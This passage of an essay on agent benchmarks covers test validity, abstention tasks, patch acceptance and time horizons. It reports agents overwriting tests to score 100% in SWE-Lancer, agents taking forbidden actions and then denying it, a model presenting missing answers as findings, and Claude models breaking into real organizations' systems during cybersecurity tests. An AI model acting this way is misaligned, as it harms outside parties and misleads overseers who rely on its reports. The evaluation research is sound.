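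The largest gains came from repairs that mainly changed the tests. On five tasks, these repairs raised the pass rate from at most 15% to more than 50%, accounting for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often been producing valid solutions that the tests rejected, so a benchmark can sometimes be made fairer without longer instructions.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (identical rankings would give 1). Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain, and some repairs made the tests stricter.

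A ranking can thus be roughly right even when the scores are badly wrong. Either version would have led to the same choice between a strong agent and a weak one, but the order of two agents with similar scores was unreliable. The scores could also have misled someone by 12 points if they needed to know whether an agent could complete 70% of such jobs.

Other repairs may change rankings more. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them. Removing the flagged tasks changed the models' ranking and raised the average score by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of this rise may not come from removing unfair tasks, because removing any tasks that agents usually fail raises the average, even if those tasks are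 hard but fair.

The repairs to Terminal-Bench left the kind of work unchanged, so its stable ranking doesn't mean that a ranking would stay the same if agents had to make more of the decisions. In τ-Knowledge's banking tasks, the order of the models did change once they had to find the documents themselves.

### The agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, put together the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions:

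- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has succeeded at the task.

A task lacks task validity if a capable agent can't solve it, for example because it depends on an unguessable function name, or if an agent can pass it through a shortcut. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, had a flaw in outcome validity because its tests varied the numbers given to the code but never the shape of the data. Faulty code passed, and scores were about 31 points too high. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

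In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The empty-reply agent scores much lower on the retail tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible.

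The empty agent passes without reading the request or the airline's rules, so it doesn't need the ability that the tasks target. One could equally blame the grader, because it passes an agent that never replies, and that agent has failed if the job is to handle the customer's request. Either way, the overall score is weak evidence of how well an agent recognizes impossible requests, since GPT-4o's 35% could in principle have come entirely from tasks where nothing needed doing.

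The checklist recommends that benchmark developers publish the scores of trivial agents like this one. Running an agent that does nothing takes little effort and shows how much of a score an agent can get without doing the tasks. Finding a better grader takes more work. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, used a language model to judge its impossible tasks, which also accepted empty replies.

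### Rules the agent can find

To test workflow selection fairly, a designer has to let the agent choose the workflow and make sure it can find the information it needs. A bank's procedure can go in the document collection, and the git rule could go in the project's security guidelines.

Bercovich suggests checking that the reference solution works through the problem as an agent would, running commands that reveal the fault before it repairs anything. If it goes straight to the answer, it may rely on something only the author knew. The same check would work well for a test of workflow selection, where the reference solution should find the rule using the agent's own tools.

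This takes a lot of writing. The author needs believable documents, including ones for procedures that don't apply, and reviewers have to check that none contradicts the intended rule. The score will also partly measure how well the agent searches.

Some professional rules aren't written down. A designer could ask several experienced programmers to build the small version of git from the same instructions, and test for the missing check only if nearly all of them included it. That would be fair, but it could take days of skilled work for each task. It would also leave out any rule that good programmers disagree about.

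### Requests that call for no action

SWE-bench never penalizes an agent for answering every bug report with a code change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) show how a designer can correct this with existing tasks. They applied the correct fix to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug reports. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. This is realistic, as duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

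The five models the researchers tested made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the program alone in 60.5% of tasks. This fell to 36.5% when the researchers told it to edit the code, and to 47.5% when they told it to reproduce the bug before addressing it. It rose to 88.5% when they added that the model could abstain if there was nothing to fix.

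In 150 tasks, an incorrect fix was already in place and the agent should have changed the code. GPT-5.4 mini left it alone in 77.3% of these tasks when given only the bug report, and in 93.6% when also given the option to abstain. The extra instruction made the agent less likely to change the code, but no better at telling working code from broken code.

A designer therefore has to be careful about mentioning the option to do nothing or to ask. In their tests, Pu and colleagues warned agents in the instructions that a task "may be missing critical information" but left them to decide whether to ask. Such a warning is a hint, but the designer can keep it from giving away the answer by using the same wording in tasks that need action and tasks that don't.

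AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, scores the two kinds of task in pairs, which also removes the reward for doing nothing. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability *p* gets both tasks in a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best model scored 59.5%.

Pairs double the number of runs and make requests that call for no action far more common than they are at most workplaces. Designers should therefore also publish the two success rates separately, so that a company can weight them to match its own requests.

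Someone also has to check that there really is nothing for the agent to do. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 AgentAbstain pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed. The remaining few percent matter little when agents score 60%, but would matter a lot if they scored 95%.

### A reason for refusing

An agent that refuses should also have to explain why. In AgentAbstain, stopping silently counts as a failure. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents should have held back, they stopped silently, which did no damage but gave the user no clear refusal or question. In another 2.6%, agents took the forbidden action and then claimed they hadn't. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* separates clarification, refusal, deferral and empty output, so an agent that asks a useful question isn't grouped with one that has crashed.

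Grading an agent's reasons is harder than checking a database. AgentAbstain uses a language model as the judge, and in the half of its pairs where the agent only has to provide information, the model's judgment alone decides the result. Terminal-Bench's rules allow language-model judges only in exceptional cases, when the task designer can show that they almost never make mistakes.

A designer could instead have the agent pick its reason from a fixed list, so that a program can check the choice. But a specific reason, such as "account less than 14 days old", would tell the agent which rule to look for. Broad reasons, such as "not permitted" or "already done", reveal less but are easier to guess correctly.

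### More than one right answer

Under the checklist, graders should accept every final state that a successful attempt could produce. Bercovich describes a file-permissions task that had two sets of tests. One checked whether the right people had the right access, and the other compared the permission settings directly with the expected ones. The second set could reject an agent that achieved the same result with different settings.

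Listing every acceptable result is difficult. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It failed the task as written, although its solution was better for the customer. (The airline might have disagreed.)

Tests that accept many solutions can also accept bad ones. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 successful attempts on five benchmarks. For each attempt, a language model looked for requirements that the agent might have missed and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second model agreed that the prompt justified it. By this standard, 34.4% of the successes violated a requirement. The figure was 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% for DeepSWE, whose behavior-based tests leave more design decisions to the agent. DeepSWE's tests may be fairer to unusual solutions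 than older benchmarks' tests, but they also seem to accept many incomplete solutions.

These percentages depend on how accurately the models interpreted the prompts. Yao and colleagues also tried a method that takes less work, which reuses the tests written for one attempt on other attempts at the same task. About half of the attempts it rejected had passed the full audit. They attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts, so it is still hard to tell a missed requirement from a choice the prompt left open.

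The full audit is also expensive. On the three benchmarks used to compare the methods, the cheaper one cost $4,037, which was 84.6% less than the full audit. The full audit must therefore have cost about $26,000, or $9 for each successful attempt.

The most useful tasks for measuring workflow selection have a few acceptable procedures and some tempting wrong ones. If almost any procedure works, the score is weak evidence of how well the agent chooses.

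### Publishing both scores

Many of these disputes would matter less if benchmarks reported each agent's score with and without the procedure supplied. *AM-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for missing information, using 48 fully specified tasks and six underspecified versions of each, for a total of 336. It grades task completion separately from compliance with the rules. A similar benchmark for workflow selection would pair each full task with a version that leaves out only the procedure.

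Each extra version of a task adds another full set of runs. Publishing the version that supplies the procedure also puts the right procedures online, where developers may train models on them. A designer could guard against this by keeping some tasks private, but then outsiders couldn't check them.

Time limits can also distort the comparison, because an agent that has to find its procedure needs longer. In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs, more than half of the failures were timeouts. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, another agent program, but most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. If both conditions have the same tight limit, some of the drop in score that seems to come from choosing a procedure may come from running out of time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and frontier models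 rarely run out of time.

It also helps to decide early how much to tell the agent, because changing the instructions later means running every agent again. If only the grader changes, testers can regrade the old attempts. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to which of the two a change requires.

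## From benchmark score to readiness for use

Every SWE-bench task requires a code change, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent can tell which bug reports need one. The score suits a company reasonably well if an engineer reads the incoming reports and assigns the agent only those that need a code change. If another company sends the same agent every report as it arrives, the agent has to make that decision itself, and the score leaves out part of its job.

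A benchmark that supplies part of the workflow therefore overstates an agent's readiness only if nobody supplies that part when a company uses the agent. The benchmark can't show whether anyone will, because that depends on the company.

### Who designs the workflow at work

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that in 16 of 20 case studies, the team had laid out the agent's workflow beforehand. One agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each task by itself, but the overall objectives are fixed. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarizes the survey, reports that it covered 306 practitioners and that 74% of the agents depend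 mainly on people to evaluate them.

A benchmark that fixes the type of work is a fair match for agents like these. SWE-bench may even leave the agent more freedom than it would have on the job, since the agent can decide whether to reproduce a bug before fixing it.

But the teams restricted their agents to make them reliable, so their practice is no evidence that agents choose procedures well. If anything, it suggests that the teams doubted it. The figures also date from 2025, and agents can now work unattended for much longer. Even with a fixed sequence, a person or program still has to decide whether a case belongs with the coverage agent, and the agent's score doesn't include mistakes in that decision.

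A company can check with little effort whether giving an agent a fixed workflow would help. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers gave agents the procedure that human workers had followed. One agent had failed to collect data from a set of bills into a spreadsheet. With the human procedure, it opened the bills one by one, extracted the data and got the spreadsheet right. In another case, the agent couldn't navigate the files, and the procedure made no difference, probably because the agent already knew the steps but couldn't carry them out. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often a procedure helps, but the same check would work on a company's own tasks.

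### Unsorted requests

Suppose 60 of 100 bug reports need a code change, and the other 40 are duplicates, misunderstandings or too vague to act on. The agent fixes 80% of the real bugs and correctly leaves the code alone for half of the other reports. Gloaguen and colleagues found about the same rate when they gave agents reports of already-fixed bugs. The agent handles 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 50% = 68% of the reports correctly, 12 points below its score on the real bugs alone.

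The reviewers would notice a larger difference. If the agent submits a patch for every real bug, it submits 80 patches in all, and 48 of them are good. An engineer who expected four in five patches to be good would find that only three in five were, and would spend part of the day reading repairs to code that wasn't broken.

The 60/40 split is invented, and the real mix must vary a great deal between projects. A company can take its own mix from its issue tracker, which normally shows whether each report ended in a fix, as a duplicate, as "not a bug" or without a reply. (The last group needs some care. A report that nobody answered may describe a real bug that nobody had time for.)

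Testing more kinds of work doesn't solve this problem. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) finds that mathematics, coding and similar topics take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. Its pipeline can write test questions for 2,087 work activities across 1,016 occupations. A language model checks that each question resembles real work and contains all the information needed to answer it. The paper also uses real questions people have asked chatbots, after filtering out the low-quality ones.

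Both steps make the answers easier to grade, but like SWE-bench's filters, they also remove some of the requests that a worker would have to ask about. A benchmark can therefore match a company's line of business exactly without including requests as unclear as the ones the company receives.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Even on assigned bugs, a project wouldn't always want a patch that passes SWE-bench's hidden tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this difference in March 2026. Four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

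Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests were rejecting good patches. That happened on only one of the 27 tasks involved, so in the main analysis METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

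The two differences imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% were also good enough for a maintainer, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the models' passing patches and 68% of the human ones.

METR's standard error doesn't account for the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since their projects had already merged them. If that raised the 68%, the real gap is smaller than 24 points. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which appeared in all three projects.

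When maintainers turned a patch down, they gave a main reason.

| Reason for rejection | What the maintainer found | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Mostly execution, perhaps sometimes a poor choice of repair |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something else in the project | Execution |
| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Code quality |
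| Other | The maintainer documented no specific reason | Unknown |

Workflow selection can explain very little of this. Each issue in the sample had already been resolved by a merged code change, so no agent could go wrong by writing a patch when none was needed. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and had no reason to reply that the program was working as intended. Some of the failures in core functionality may come from agents that patched a symptom when the code needed a redesign. That is a choice of procedure in a narrow sense, since someone had already decided that the job was to change the code.

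An agent that never looks up the project's style rules might well need only an instruction to read them, though one could argue that it has skipped a step in the right workflow. METR itself expects better prompting to solve many of the code-quality problems. The 24 points are therefore good evidence that SWE-bench scores overstate how useful agents' patches are, but almost no evidence about whether agents can choose a workflow. A company with unsorted reports could get patches that are less useful than the scores suggest, and could also lose out when agents choose the wrong workflow.

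The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many failures became less serious, shifting from failed tests to poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if only the leading model of each period counts. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the current gap between acceptance and the automatic score is unknown.

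METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human developers usually fix and resubmit a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable patches. At a company where engineers send comments back to the agent, the 24 points are better read as extra reviewing than as unfixed bugs. A company that merges every patch that passes its tests would merge the bad ones too.

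METR was generous to the agents in other respects, removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

### Long tasks with checkable answers

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short. To find out how agents do on longer tasks, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50% time horizon" as the task length at which this curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

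The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models now carry out jobs very well once somebody has specified them and a program can check the results.

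The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The horizons are also defined by a 50% chance of success, which is a low standard for work that nobody will check.

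Models do less well on tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 just good enough at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had judged models to be well short of that standard. Matt Putz of METR thinks it will stay hard to identify trends on tasks like these.

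Designing an evaluation involves deciding what to measure and how, so choosing a method is a larger part of the job than it is in fixing a bug. It also takes taste and knowledge of what other people have tried. METR's results don't show which of these the models lacked. To find out, somebody would have to give the models a good method and see whether their evaluations improved.

AI developers see a similar difference in their own work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI published more detailed results in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents completed, without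 human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

So agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI, and on tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He finds that the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based estimates are extrapolated from a general index of capability, so the ratios are rough, but they are still much too large for ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 to explain.

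These figures could have several explanations. Tasks at work depend on context that the agent may not have, the software is messier, and colleagues may expect more than a result that passes a test. The agent may also have to choose the workflow itself. The figures support the general claim that scores on well-specified tasks overstate readiness, but they don't show how much of the overstatement is due to workflow selection, because none of them separates it from the other causes.

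In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs from Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these newer models and four others also fell short of the standard for employees.

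Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. But one of the worst mistakes was a failure to check a result, not a poor choice of procedure. GPT-6 Astra was right to run a pilot experiment, but it set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

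The final set leaves out one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could already do it. The model produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An agent can evidently be ready for a single chosen task while still being some way from ready for the job that includes it.

### When the instructions are false

The information in an incomplete request is normally true. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which the instructions were false. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The models then gained unauthorized access to the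 systems of real organizations.

The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. In terms of the five stages, the models misidentified the kind of case because they followed the task specification. The right procedure was to stop once the signs appeared.

The models saw many signs that their environment was real and responded to them differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a complete replica, but later realized its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

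In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying the models had "arguably reasonably" believed what they were told. Anthropic revised this in September after a fuller investigation, concluding that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward explanations that let them continue.

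The revised account is better supported. Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents and edited what they could see. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognize them as signs of a real system. The model could evidently recognize the signs, but did so less well when it had a task to finish. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept going in most of its reruns.

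Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized it. A prompt that listed the permitted systems might therefore have prevented that incident. It is less clear that such a prompt would have stopped Mythos 5, and a false statement about internet access can't explain everything that model did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

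The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it tried to abort the task and found it couldn't. Agents in AgentBench's household environment also had no way to give up on a task.

Incidents this serious seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. But most of those runs presumably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system, so the search doesn't show how often a model would go wrong if its instructions were false. The conditions were also unusual, since the task was to attack a computer and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

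In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Whenever the newer models did so, they had first stated that the environment was a simulation. This time they were right, so it's hard to know how well the 30% figure would apply to real systems.

Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed any of this. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems, but it has since added one.

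Ordinary benchmarks could include a milder version. The instructions might say that a database is a test copy and that the agent can delete old records freely, while the records show customers placing orders that morning. In a matching task, the database would look like a test copy, and the agent should go ahead. The pair would show whether an agent checks its instructions against what it finds, which it doesn't need to do on a benchmark whose instructions are always true.
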